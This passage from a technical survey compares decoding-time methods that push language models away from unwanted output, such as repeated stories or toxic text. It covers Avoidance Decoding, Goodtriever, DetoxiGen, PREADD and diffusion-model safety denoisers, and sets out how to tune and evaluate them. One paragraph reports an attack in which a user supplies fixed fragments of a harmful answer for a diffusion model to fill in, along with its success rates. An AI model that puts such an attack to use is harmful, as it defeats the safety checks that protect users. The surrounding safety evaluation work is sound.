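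Park, Jhang and Jung (2026) also use a falling weight for the token-level penalty in *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation*, and they attribute this schedule to the 2025 method. Kong and colleagues used a falling weight too. Avoidance Decoding is therefore best implemented with sigmoid(T₀ − t).

With that correction, γ is 0.997 at token 20, 0.75 at token 25 and 0.503 at token 30. Most of the change happens within about ten tokens, and the concept-level similarity keeps half the weight for the rest of the story.

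Park and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the penalty applies to. Their derivation from Bayes' rule subtracts it from logits, but the last step of their algorithm has the same form as contrastive search, which uses probabilities, and they call the quantity in that step the "logit probability". In the trunk example, if the penalty is subtracted from probabilities, the similarity gap of 0.24 between "corpse" and "lantern" can overturn a probability gap of up to 0.48. If it were subtracted from logits, the same similarity gap could overturn odds of only about 1.6 to 1, and "corpse" would win again. Such a weak penalty could hardly have changed the stories as much as it did in their tests, so probabilities are the more likely reading. Kong and colleagues also used probabilities in their implementation.

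### Automatic tests on short stories

Park and colleagues collected 20 story prompts from ReedsyPrompts and WritingPrompts. Four models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, each wrote 15 stories of 200 tokens per prompt. The competing methods included several kinds of sampling, contrastive search, diverse beam search (which penalizes similarity between groups of partial texts) and GPT-4o.

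BLEU measures how many word sequences the stories share, and sentence similarity is the average cosine between their Sentence-BERT embeddings. GPT-o4-mini rated the diversity of each set of 15 stories, given here out of 100, and the degeneration of each story from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues treat an average degeneration above 0.1 as a serious loss of quality. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B on ReedsyPrompts:

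| Method | BLEU (lower is more varied) | Sentence similarity (lower is more varied) | Diversity | Degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 1.92 | 50.47 | 22.60 | 0.01 |
| Top-p sampling | 1.25 | 47.22 | 23.25 | 0.09 |
| Contrastive search | 52.14 | 66.18 | 17.60 | 0.00 |
| Diverse beam search | 11.99 | 58.81 | 25.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.57 | 51.89 | 22.25 | 0.04 |
| Concept-level penalty only | 0.61 | 25.25 | 69.75 | 0.15 |
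| Narrative-level penalty only | 39.87 | 71.44 | 25.25 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance Decoding | 1.04 | 27.56 | 65.40 | 0.02 |

Avoidance Decoding scored 2.6 times as high for diversity as the best competing method, with little degeneration. The gain was smaller with Llama 3B (54.25 against 34.25) and Llama 8B (58.60 against 29.90), and degeneration was higher, at 0.09 and 0.10. The ReedsyPrompts results for Qwen 7B appear to contain a copying error, because four of the six figures for Avoidance Decoding, including its diversity score, are identical to those for Llama 3B.

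The concept-level penalty provides nearly all the diversity. The narrative-level penalty alone left the stories more alike than ordinary sampling did, even when measured by sentence similarity, which it penalizes. The penalties on the candidates are almost equal and mostly cancel out, as probably happens with DIESEL in long responses. Without sampling, the model then writes much the same story again.

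The narrative-level term may help the full method mainly by taking weight away from the concept-level term. A simple test would be to halve the concept-level penalty after 25 tokens and leave out Sentence-BERT. If the results stayed the same, the operator could avoid computing an embedding for every candidate. With Llama 8B, the narrative-level term brought no clear benefit, since the concept-level penalty alone scored 58.30 for diversity with a degeneration of 0.08.

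The strength of the penalty has a large effect on both scores. With Llama 3B, Park and colleagues measured the following:

| β | δ | Diversity | Degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39.50 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 54.25 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 67.95 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 47.25 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.04 | 0.120 |

The row with the chosen settings exactly matches the main result for Llama 3B on ReedsyPrompts, so the method was apparently tuned on the same prompts used to test it and could do worse on new ones. β = 1 may be the better choice where fluency matters, since it caused almost no degeneration and still scored higher than every competing method.

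### What human readers thought

Seven people rated the stories from 1 to 5. Each person read three sets per method. A set contained the last five of the 15 stories, where the methods differed most.

| Method | Diversity | Creativity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.14 | 2.33 | 1.53 |
| Top-k sampling | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.94 |
| Top-p sampling | 2.71 | 3.24 | 4.00 |
| Contrastive search | 1.10 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
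| Diverse beam search | 2.95 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Concept-level penalty only | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.24 |
| Narrative-level penalty only | 1.43 | 2.62 | 4.06 |
| Avoidance Decoding | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.06 |

Avoidance Decoding came first for diversity and creativity, but it led top-k sampling in diversity by only 0.10. Each method had only about 21 ratings, with standard deviations above 1 for both, so this lead could easily be due to chance. The lead in creativity, 0.33, is larger but also uncertain. GPT-o4-mini, by contrast, had rated Avoidance Decoding almost three times as diverse as top-k sampling with Mistral 7B.

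The loss of fluency is clearer. Human raters scored Avoidance Decoding lower than all ten competing methods except plain sampling. The automatic degeneration score of 0.02 did not reflect this loss. One reason may be that the automatic score averages all 15 stories, while the human raters saw only the last five, which the program wrote with the most negative examples in memory.

The human ratings also show that sentence similarity and BLEU are more reliable measures of diversity than GPT-o4-mini's score. Their correlations with the ratings were −0.72 and −0.68, compared with 0.46 for GPT-o4-mini's score. The claim of 2.6 times the diversity depends on GPT-o4-mini's score. With Mistral 7B, Avoidance Decoding still has a large advantage over top-p sampling on sentence similarity, but the two are close on BLEU.

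### Problems with the comparison

Unlike Avoidance Decoding, the competing methods had the earlier stories in their prompts. This risked copying, and Park and colleagues suggest that it also hurt contrastive search in particular. The prompt changed with every story, so the same word had a different hidden state each time, and its similarity to the earlier use became too small to trigger a strong penalty. The low score for contrastive search is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a fixed prompt. It would have been useful to also test top-k and top-p sampling without the earlier stories in the prompt, because most people would generate 15 stories that way.

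The choice of temperature may also have disadvantaged sampling. Park and colleagues ran every method at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, then reported results at the temperature that most often kept average degeneration at or below 0.1. This rule favours low temperatures, at which sampling produces less variety. Reporting the most diverse result within the 0.1 limit would have been fairer.

Both the narrative-level penalty and the evaluation use Sentence-BERT, but this overlap probably matters little here. The narrative-level penalty had the highest sentence similarity, while the concept-level penalty, which doesn't use Sentence-BERT, had the lowest. A separate embedding model for the evaluation, which Kong and colleagues used, would still be better. Such overlap normally makes a result suspect, because a program can lower a similarity score without making the texts any more different to a reader.

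Nonsense can count as diversity, which is a harder problem to avoid. In the 2026 tests by Park, Jhang and Jung, top-k sampling had the highest diversity rating, 0.93 out of 1, and a degeneration score of 0.98. Kong and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a model to move away from its earlier outputs. Separate runs became less alike because each broke down into different gibberish. A diversity score therefore means little without a measure of fluency.

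Park and colleagues also report that Avoidance Decoding activated more of the model's neurons as the number of stories grew, while the other methods activated fewer. They take this as evidence that the method draws on the model's "inherent creativity". But only the other methods' prompts grew longer with each story, which may explain the difference. Unusual text could also activate more neurons without being more creative.

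### When negative examples accumulate

The memory grows with every story. When the program writes the fifteenth, it compares each candidate with the hidden states of about 2,800 tokens from the 14 earlier stories, as well as 14 story embeddings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this slows decoding.

They also found that degeneration increased with the number of stories, although the full method degenerated less than the concept-level penalty alone. They attribute this to the model exhausting its creative capacity, but the formula suggests a simpler cause. As with a longer list of descriptions in DIESEL, each added story can only raise the similarity scores. The penalty therefore lowers the scores of one natural continuation after another, until a less natural one scores highest. Using only the maximum limits the penalty on any one token, but not the number of tokens that receive a large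 penalty.

Park and colleagues suggest storing only a fixed number of recent stories. This limits storage and computation, but the program may then repeat stories it no longer stores. If the memory holds five stories, the first has dropped out by the time the program writes the seventh. That first story was written with no penalty, so it is the one the model is most likely to produce by default, and only its resemblance to the five stories still in memory now discourages the program from writing it again. An operator could instead keep only the first 25 or 30 tokens of every story, where the concept-level penalty has the most weight. For 14 stories, that would leave about 400 hidden states instead of 2,800.

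With Llama 3B, the average degeneration of Avoidance Decoding exceeded 0.1 only when the maximum story length reached 2,000 tokens. The competing methods reached high levels of degeneration at shorter lengths, but their prompts contained all the earlier stories, so they had to process far more text.

Kong and colleagues had three copies of Llama 3 8B talk to one another for 200 rounds with no set topic. The penalty had a short memory: it discouraged each copy from writing text similar to at most six utterances, all from the previous three rounds. It did not make the conversations more varied. Their average distance from their own opening rounds was 0.110 with the penalty and 0.144 without it, and the average distance between separate conversations was 0.108 with the penalty and 0.214 without it.

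The design partly explains this result. The penalty never compared one conversation with another, so it could not directly push them apart. It also replaced sampling at a temperature of 0.9 with a rule that always picks the highest-scoring token, and the loss of randomness probably made the conversations more alike. The smaller distance from the opening rounds is more informative for anyone considering a penalty with limited memory, because a text can avoid its last three rounds and still keep returning to the same few subjects.

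### Cheaper ways to avoid earlier outputs

Park, Jhang and Jung designed their 2026 method mainly to reduce computation. Avoidance Decoding runs the model on every candidate. The newer method instead calculates once per step how the similarity changes with the logits, then moves all the logits in the direction that reduces the similarity. In their tests, Avoidance Decoding needed about 126 times as many arithmetic operations as the newer method and took 3.73 times as long.

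The newer method needs less computation, but its output was worse on a small model. With Llama 3B on ReedsyPrompts, it had a diversity of 0.68 and a degeneration of 0.56, while Avoidance Decoding had 0.82 and 0.25. On Llama 70B, the newer method's degeneration fell to zero, and its diversity was 0.52, compared with 0.34 for high-temperature sampling. The method may therefore suit large models, for which running every candidate takes the most computation.

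In the same tests, Avoidance Decoding had degeneration scores of 0.25 on ReedsyPrompts and 0.27 on WritingPrompts, far above both the 0.09 reported for Llama 3B in 2025 and the limit of 0.1. Some of the increase may be because a different model, GPT-4.1, rated the text in 2026, but the original settings still may not produce fluent text.

*G2* (2025) steers a model away from its earlier answers without measuring similarity. It runs the same language model with different prompts. One prompt contains the earlier answers and asks for something new, while another makes the model favour tokens that would repeat those answers. The logits from both runs guide a third run, which answers the original question. The run that favours repetition is a negative model made by prompting with only a handful of examples, without training.

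## Avoiding text like that in a labelled collection

Suppose readers of the story generator have marked thousands of its stories as horror or not horror. A negative model predicts which token a horror story would have next, so that the program can make that token less likely. The negative model can be a trained model or a lookup in the collection. For a lookup, the program measures similarity between contexts by finding places where the preceding text resembles the current story, then checks which token followed.

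### How Goodtriever chooses a token

*GOODTRIEVER* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) used this method to reduce toxic language, such as insults, threats and hate speech. It first runs the language model over two sets of online comments, one toxic and one acceptable. For every position in every comment, it stores the model's vector for the text up to that point, paired with the next token. With GPT-2 Large, this produced 9.4 million toxic pairs and 41.7 million acceptable ones.

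During generation, the program does the following at every position:

1. It takes the model's logits, z, and the vector for the text so far. It keeps only the top-p candidates, with p at 0.9.
2. In each store, it finds the 1,024 contexts whose vectors are nearest to the current one, by ordinary straight-line distance, d.
3. It gives each neighbour a weight of exp(−d/T), with T = 100. It adds up the weights of neighbours that share a next token and rescales the totals to sum to 1. This produces a distribution p⁻ from the toxic store and p⁺ from the acceptable one, with logits z⁻ and z⁺.
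4. It samples a token from softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), with α = 2.

The last step multiplies each probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales. This is the usual penalty on logits, with α as the penalty strength and log(p⁻/p⁺) as the similarity score. If both distributions are accurate, then by Bayes' rule, choosing the token multiplies the odds that the text is toxic by p⁻/p⁺. The similarity score has no upper limit, unlike a cosine, so a token can lose nearly all its probability.

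In the trunk story, the top-p cut-off leaves "corpse", "letter" and "lantern". Suppose the program retrieves four neighbours from each store. In the horror store, "corpse" follows two contexts at distance 100, "letter" follows one at 150 and "lantern" follows one at 200. The four neighbours have weights of 0.37, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14, so "corpse" gets 67% of the total. In the other store, "letter" follows contexts at 100 and 150, "lantern" follows one at 100 and "corpse" follows one at 200.

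| Candidate | Probability | p⁻ | p⁺ | p⁺/p⁻ | New probability, α = 1 | New probability, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpse | 51% | 67% | 12% | 0.18 | 7% | 0.5% |
| letter | 31% | 20% | 54% | 2.65 | 58% | 61% |
| lantern | 19% | 12% | 34% | 2.72 | 36% | 39% |

If none of the horror neighbours had continued with "lantern", p⁻ would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Anyone implementing it has to choose a small minimum probability, which limits how far a missing token can rise or fall.

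The search needs only one vector per position, and the language model has already computed it. DIESEL and Avoidance Decoding need a new vector for every candidate.

### Results with GPT-2 Large

Pozzobon and colleagues generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings. Perspective API, an online service, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest rating among the 25, averaged over all openings. Goodtriever lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. Goodtriever also reduced the share of openings with at least one continuation rated above 0.5 from 25% to 4%.

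Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another model (here GPT-2 XL), rose from 24.66 to 27.11. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, although repetitive text also scores low.

DExperts had almost the same results, with 0.21 for toxicity and 27.15 for perplexity. But it runs its expert and anti-expert alongside the main model at every step, which made generation take 212% longer than with GPT-2 Large alone, compared with 77% longer for Goodtriever. Goodtriever instead needs storage for 51 million vectors, which take up about 130 gigabytes before compression, at 1,280 coordinates per vector and two bytes per coordinate.

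The effect was weaker with OPT, another family of models. Toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.34 with the 1.3-billion-parameter version and to 0.31 with the 6.7-billion one. Pozzobon and colleagues had to change α to 0.5 and T to 500 to get satisfactory results. The stored vectors come from one model, so an operator who changes models has to rebuild the stores.

### Why examples of acceptable text help

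Pozzobon and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the toxic store and used the base model's logits in place of z⁺. Toxicity was nearly as low, at 0.23, but perplexity rose to 38.51.

The likely reason is that toxic comments consist mostly of ordinary English. If "and" has a probability of 20% in both stores, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is 1 and the penalty doesn't change the word's weight. If p⁺ comes from the base model instead, and the model gives "and" only 5%, the ratio is 0.25, and with α = 1.5 the penalty reduces the word's weight to an eighth. Online comments differ from the model's usual text in many ways besides toxicity, and using the toxic store alone penalizes all these differences. Comparing it with acceptable comments from the same website removes most of the penalty for differences unrelated to toxicity.

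The settings may explain part of the gap, because the toxic-only version used T = 25 instead of 100. A lower T concentrates the weight on the nearest neighbours, and Pozzobon and colleagues found that raising T reduced perplexity.

For the story generator, the acceptable examples should therefore come from the same generator and resemble the horror stories, except that they contain no horror. If the horror stories were all set in old houses and the acceptable ones in space, the program would learn to avoid old houses.

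### How many examples and neighbours

Even small stores reduced toxicity. In tests on 100 openings, Pozzobon and colleagues varied the toxic store from 10,000 to 10 million tokens and the acceptable one from 500,000 to 40 million, and expected maximum toxicity never exceeded 0.26. Store size affected fluency much more. When the toxic store held 10 million tokens, perplexity fell from 98 to 29 as the acceptable store grew from 500,000 to 40 million tokens. With 10,000 toxic tokens, perplexity was below 20, but the continuations were also less varied, which suggests repetition rather than better writing.

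Retrieving equal numbers of neighbours from both stores gave the best control over fluency. With 1,024 toxic neighbours and one acceptable one, perplexity was around 2,000, compared with about 30 when the program retrieved 1,024 of each. A single neighbour puts all of p⁺ on one token, whether or not that token suits the sentence. These tests also ran without the top-p cut-off, which would have excluded the most implausible tokens.

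Text can be labelled automatically. With stores of about 600,000 toxic and 900,000 acceptable tokens, the output's toxicity was 0.18 when Perspective API supplied the labels and 0.22 when people did. This doesn't show that automatic labels are better, because Perspective API also rated the output. The program may simply have learned to avoid text that Perspective API rates as toxic.

An operator can add or delete examples without training anything. To test this, Pozzobon and colleagues added toxic comments about five subjects, such as politics and race, one subject at a time. They used between 1,284 and 2,389 comments per subject and prompted the model with toxic comments.

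| Method, after all five subjects | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.63 |
| DExperts, trained on each new subject in turn | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on all subjects each time | 0.37 |

Goodtriever performed almost as well as the method that retrained its models on all the data. In the story generator, a story that a reader marks today could affect tomorrow's stories.

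### Nine languages

Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, tested Goodtriever with mGPT, a multilingual model, and 600 translated prompts. Using comments written in each language, Goodtriever reduced expected maximum toxicity by 38%, from 0.37 to 0.23, across English and five other European languages. The reduction ranged from 23% in Portuguese to 55% in Spanish. DExperts reduced toxicity by 28% on the same measure.

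Comments translated from English worked better than original ones, with a reduction of 44%, even though the translated collections were smaller and translation usually lowers a comment's toxicity rating. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that Perspective API learned largely from translated comments, which would make the translated collections resemble what it detects. If so, the 44% may overstate the benefit to people who speak these languages.

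For Arabic, Hindi and Korean, Goodtriever reduced toxicity by 31% and DExperts by 13% when every language had translations of the same comments. When each language had different comments, DExperts reduced toxicity by 43%, while Goodtriever did worse than it had with the translations. Training lets a model carry over what it learns from one language to another, so varied data helps DExperts more. Goodtriever's advantage in these three languages therefore depends on whether the operator uses the same comments for each language.

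### Negative models without a store

A negative model can be trained on examples instead of looking them up. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, made one by training a soft prompt, which is 100 vectors placed before the text as if they were tokens. They trained these vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments and left the language model unchanged. The model continues text in a toxic way with the soft prompt and writes normally without it.

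The system, DetoxiGen, runs the model with and without the soft prompt at every step. It combines each token's two probabilities as P + α(P − N), where P comes from the run without the soft prompt, N comes from the run with it, and α is 5. It then sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. Any token with N at least 1.2 times P gets a probability of zero, so the formula often bans tokens outright rather than just making them less likely. At least one candidate always survives, because the candidates' P values add up to at least 90%, and eliminating them all would require their N values to add up to more than 100%.

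With GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.254, while perplexity rose only from 25.45 to 27.54. The toxicity figures are not comparable with Goodtriever's because the scoring service changes over time.

DetoxiGen kept its text fluent without any acceptable examples, which Goodtriever could not do. One explanation is that both of DetoxiGen's runs use the same model, so their predictions are mostly the same for ordinary words and differ mainly in toxicity. Tests with mismatched models support this. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-2 Large had a toxicity of 0.254 with its own soft prompt but 0.340 with a soft prompt attached to GPT-2 Small. Niu and colleagues likewise suggest that two distributions from the same model are more compatible.

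*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) needs no training. It runs the model with and without an opening sentence stating that the following text contains negative stereotypes, threats or profanity. At the paper's penalty strength of 1, a token that becomes twice as likely after this sentence loses half its weight, while a token whose probability stays the same keeps its weight. For the story generator, the sentence might be "The following is a horror story about ghosts and murder."

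On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, this lowered the average toxicity of OPT-6.7B's continuations from 0.375 to 0.299 and raised perplexity from 62.9 to 69.1. Human raters judged 44% of the continuations toxic, down from 56%. Telling the model to avoid toxic language instead raised toxicity to 0.441. OPT-6.7B was not trained to follow instructions, so current chat models may respond differently.

Pei and colleagues also tried using a labelled collection. For each prompt, the program replaced the written description before the text with the most similar of 1,000 toxic sentences. This worked slightly better on random prompts (0.122 against 0.134) but worse on toxic ones (0.326 against 0.299), so a well-written description can do as well as a retrieved example.

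The simplest negative model counts short sequences in the text so far. *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses one to prevent repetition. If the story already contains "lifted the lid" and has just produced "lifted the" again, the negative model predicts "lid". It combines predictions based on the last two tokens, the last token and no context, giving the most weight to the longest match. From the language model's six most probable next tokens, the program picks the one with the highest P − 3N, where P is the token's probability under the language model and N is its probability under the negative model.

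Counting adds almost no computation, so the method was as fast as greedy decoding. It was also more reliable than contrastive search on GPT-2 Medium, one of the models whose hidden states lie close together. On news text, contrastive search scored 0.03 for diversity and the counting method scored 0.94, close to the human score of 0.92. But it also penalizes names that ought to recur, such as "Mara". Yang and colleagues suggest that future versions could exempt them.

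A second version matches hidden states instead of exact tokens, which makes it a small Goodtriever store built from the current text. An operator could also count sequences in the marked horror stories, but would need matching counts from acceptable stories to keep the program from penalizing every common English phrase.

| Negative model | What the operator supplies | Extra work for each token |
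|---|---|---|
| Goodtriever | Unwanted and acceptable examples, stored as vectors | A search of both stores |
| DExperts | The same examples, used to train two models | Running two more models |
| DetoxiGen | Unwanted examples, used to train a soft prompt | A second run of the model |
| PREADD | A sentence inviting unwanted text | A second run of the model |
| Sequence counts | Nothing beyond the text so far | Almost none |

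All of these need access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to keep the benefit of retrieval without the stores. *Memory Decoder* (2025) trains a small model to imitate the distributions that nearest-neighbour search would produce. The method is meant to improve a language model on a specialized subject, but an operator could train one small model on horror and another on acceptable stories. Adding an example would then require more training, which would remove one of Goodtriever's main advantages.

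*UniDetox* (2025) uses a toxic negative model only once. It subtracts that model's predictions while generating a set of texts, then uses these texts to detoxify other models. This avoids building a negative model for every language model, but it gives up control over individual tokens during decoding.

Other recent methods resemble PREADD. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages the desired behaviour with one that discourages it. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes ROSE, which penalizes the tokens that a deliberately harmful prompt makes more likely. Negative data can also be harmless. Wang and colleagues describe a method that contrasts relevant passages with irrelevant ones to keep answers close to their sources.

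*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) raises a problem for evaluating all such methods. They usually restrict the candidates before applying the contrast, and this restriction alone can improve the output. In models that process images and text, a stricter cut-off made sampling increasingly like greedy decoding. The right comparison for a negative model is therefore ordinary sampling with the same cut-off. With unrestricted sampling as the baseline, a gain from the cut-off could be mistaken for an effect of the negative examples.

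### Text diffusion models, where tokens can change

Neither DIESEL nor the methods above can change a token once it has been chosen. Text diffusion models instead predict tokens for all positions at once and refine the draft over many steps. In the masked type, every position starts blank and the program fills in some at each step. Filled positions normally stay fixed, though some versions blank them again. In the uniform-state type, the draft starts as random tokens and any of them can change at any step.

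*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) adapts the use of negative examples to these models. The denoiser, SAD, compares the draft with 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts and gives more weight to closer matches. It uses the weighted texts to predict a token for each position, then moves the model's probabilities away from these predictions. The correction is strongest early on and stops before the draft is finished.

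SAD matches tokens position by position. By its published formula, a draft that repeats an unsafe text one word later would match it poorly. In October 2026, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues added a comparison of hidden states in *The Tokens Strike Back*. Before generation, their version, SADDER, averages the hidden states of harmful responses and, separately, those of safe responses to the same prompts. During generation, it applies the SAD correction only at positions where the hidden state is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one.

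The method was tested on LLaDA, a masked model with eight billion parameters, using 600 prompts that tend to draw unsafe continuations. "Best of eight" means generating eight texts and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest.

| Method | Unsafe continuations | Perplexity, unsafe prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
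| SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

Correcting only selected positions left harmless text almost unchanged but doubled perplexity on the unsafe prompts. Best of eight was safer and more fluent, but took eight times the computation. On a second set of prompts, 27.1% of SAD's continuations were unsafe, compared with 29.9% of SADDER's. SAD also had lower unsafe rates on Dream, another masked model.

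Even when every token could be revised, SADDER was not consistently safer than SAD. On one uniform-state model, UDLM, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, slightly below SAD's best result of 47.4%. On another, Duo, SAD was safer at every strength tested. Revising a token helps only if the method can identify it as unsafe, and SADDER uses a single average for all harmful responses, which may be too broad, like DIESEL's long descriptions.

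SADDER gave little protection against an attack designed for diffusion models, in which the user supplies fixed pieces of a harmful answer and the model fills the gaps. On the chat version of Dream, the attack succeeded 77.7% of the time with SADDER and 82.0% without it, and a second judge rated slightly more responses unsafe with SADDER. A version that applied SAD everywhere for the first steps reduced the success rate of a different attack from 51.7% to 42.7%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests from 55.5% to 17.9%, but harmful answers to similar-looking unsafe requests rose from 0% to 6.9%.

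## Setting the strength and testing the result

The effect of λ depends on the gaps between similarity scores, so the operator has to find a suitable value by testing. The largest λ will always score best on a test that counts only unwanted text, so most of the work is measuring how λ affects the rest of the output.

### A procedure for choosing λ

The operator needs three sets of prompts. For the story generator, they could be:

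- prompts that tend to produce horror, such as a family moving into a house where a murder took place;
- harmless prompts on nearby subjects, such as a night shift in a hospital, a child's skeleton costume or a family preparing an altar for the Day of the Dead;
- ordinary prompts, such as a baking contest.

The nearby prompts are the easiest to forget, and the tests of DIESEL and GUARD included few of them.

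With the prompts written, the operator can work through these steps:

1. Set aside half of each set for the end.
2. Decide how much harm to accept, for example no more than five extra spoiled stories per hundred nearby prompts.
3. Generate stories with no penalty, but with the same candidate cut-off, temperature and maximum length as the penalised version. A stricter cut-off can change the output by itself.
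4. Measure the usual gap in similarity between likely candidates, and use it to choose a first value of λ. If the gap is 0.1, λ = 7 roughly halves the odds of the closer candidate, because exp(−0.7) is 0.50.
5. Double λ until the harmless stories suffer, then try values in between.
6. Take the highest λ within the limit and run it once on the prompts set aside in step 1.

The last step guards against choosing a value of λ that happens to suit the test prompts, which may have happened with Avoidance Decoding. The settings of any gate or halting rule should stay fixed while λ changes. A separate run with λ at zero and the halting rule on will show how much the rule achieves alone.

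### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. Each percentage is based on 300 stories, and the λ = 0 column shows results without a penalty or a halting rule.

| Prompts | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 7 | λ = 14 | λ = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Contains a listed phrase | 40% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Horror | Horror, according to a separate judge | 80% | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Horror | Horror with no listed phrase | 40% | 40% | 31% | 31% |
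| Horror | Halted | 0% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Nearby | Halted, or missing something the prompt asked for | 2% | 4% | 6% | 27% |
| Ordinary | Perplexity | 20 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| Ordinary | Different three-word sequences per word | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | Time per story, compared with no penalty | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At λ = 28, the listed phrases are gone, but nearly a third of the stories are still horror. This is paraphrase leakage, and an operator who only searched for the phrases would miss it. The judge has to be a different model from the one that computes the penalty, because a model that failed to detect a scene during decoding will probably fail to detect it again afterwards.

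Going from λ = 14 to λ = 28 removes only three more horror stories per hundred but spoils 21 more per hundred on nearby prompts, so the operator should stop at 14 or a little above. With 300 stories in each column, the difference between 34% and 31% is uncertain by about seven points either way and could easily be chance. On nearby prompts, the measured rate rises from 2% to 6%, but the true rise could be anything from one to seven points. That might exceed the limit of five, so the nearby set needs more than 300 stories.

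In this example, fewer stories halt as λ rises, because a stronger penalty keeps the text further from the cut-off. If 40% of the stories had halted at λ = 14, most of the reduction in horror would have come from halting.

The drop in different word sequences shows that the stories have become repetitive, even though the perplexity of 18 looks like an improvement in fluency. This also happens in real tests. When Pozzobon and colleagues retrained DExperts on Goodtriever's data, its perplexity was 23.1, better than the 24.7 of GPT-2 Large alone, but the share of different three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.66.

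The delay is the same at every strength above zero because the program scores the same number of candidates. The operator should measure it with as many simultaneous users as they expect.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a later version produces no horror in 300 stories. If the true failure rate is p and the stories are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million stories.

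If no tested output fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 outputs without a failure. With 300 outputs, one failure raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the system will receive. Thirty stories from each of ten prompts also make 300 stories, but they give little evidence about how the system handles other prompts. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure, and that the operator did not try many settings and report the one that showed no failures. Testing the chosen setting on the prompts set aside earlier helps with that last problem.

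Testing on randomly sampled prompts doesn't cover a user who is trying to get the unwanted text. If one prompt in a million defeats the penalty, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user can search for it, reuse it and share it. Even with ordinary prompts, if the penalty fails 1% of the time, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the unwanted text at least once. Adversarial prompts need a separate test, and its result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

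### When the automatic judge is wrong

A judge's flags become less reliable as the penalty removes more of the unwanted text. Suppose the judge catches 90% of horror stories and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 80 stories in 100 are horror, it flags about 73, and only one of those flags is wrong. If a strong penalty leaves two horror stories in 100, it flags about seven, and five of them are harmless.

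Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern with toxic language. They reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, by using a classifier to choose among up to four outputs, and by steering its hidden states. Perspective API, which also rated Goodtriever's output, scored the toxicity. The share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5% when they chose outputs with the classifier, and to 1% when they also used the strictest training filter.

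At least three people then rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per method. On average, their ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did work. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Reducing the automatic score further might mainly have removed harmless text about gay people.

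Welbl and colleagues also measured the filtered models' loss on text about and by different groups. Loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher when a model predicts text less well. Filtering the training data increased loss for every group, but more for text about women than about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

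A decoding penalty doesn't change the model's weights, so these losses don't carry over directly. But the scorer can still have the same biases, and then the penalty will make it harder for the model to write about certain groups. Average fluency is a poor way to detect this. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that rejected 99% of stories about women would therefore add no more than 0.023 per token to the loss on a 200-token story. So the operator has to count spoiled stories separately for each group, and the nearby prompts should include the dialects that users write in.

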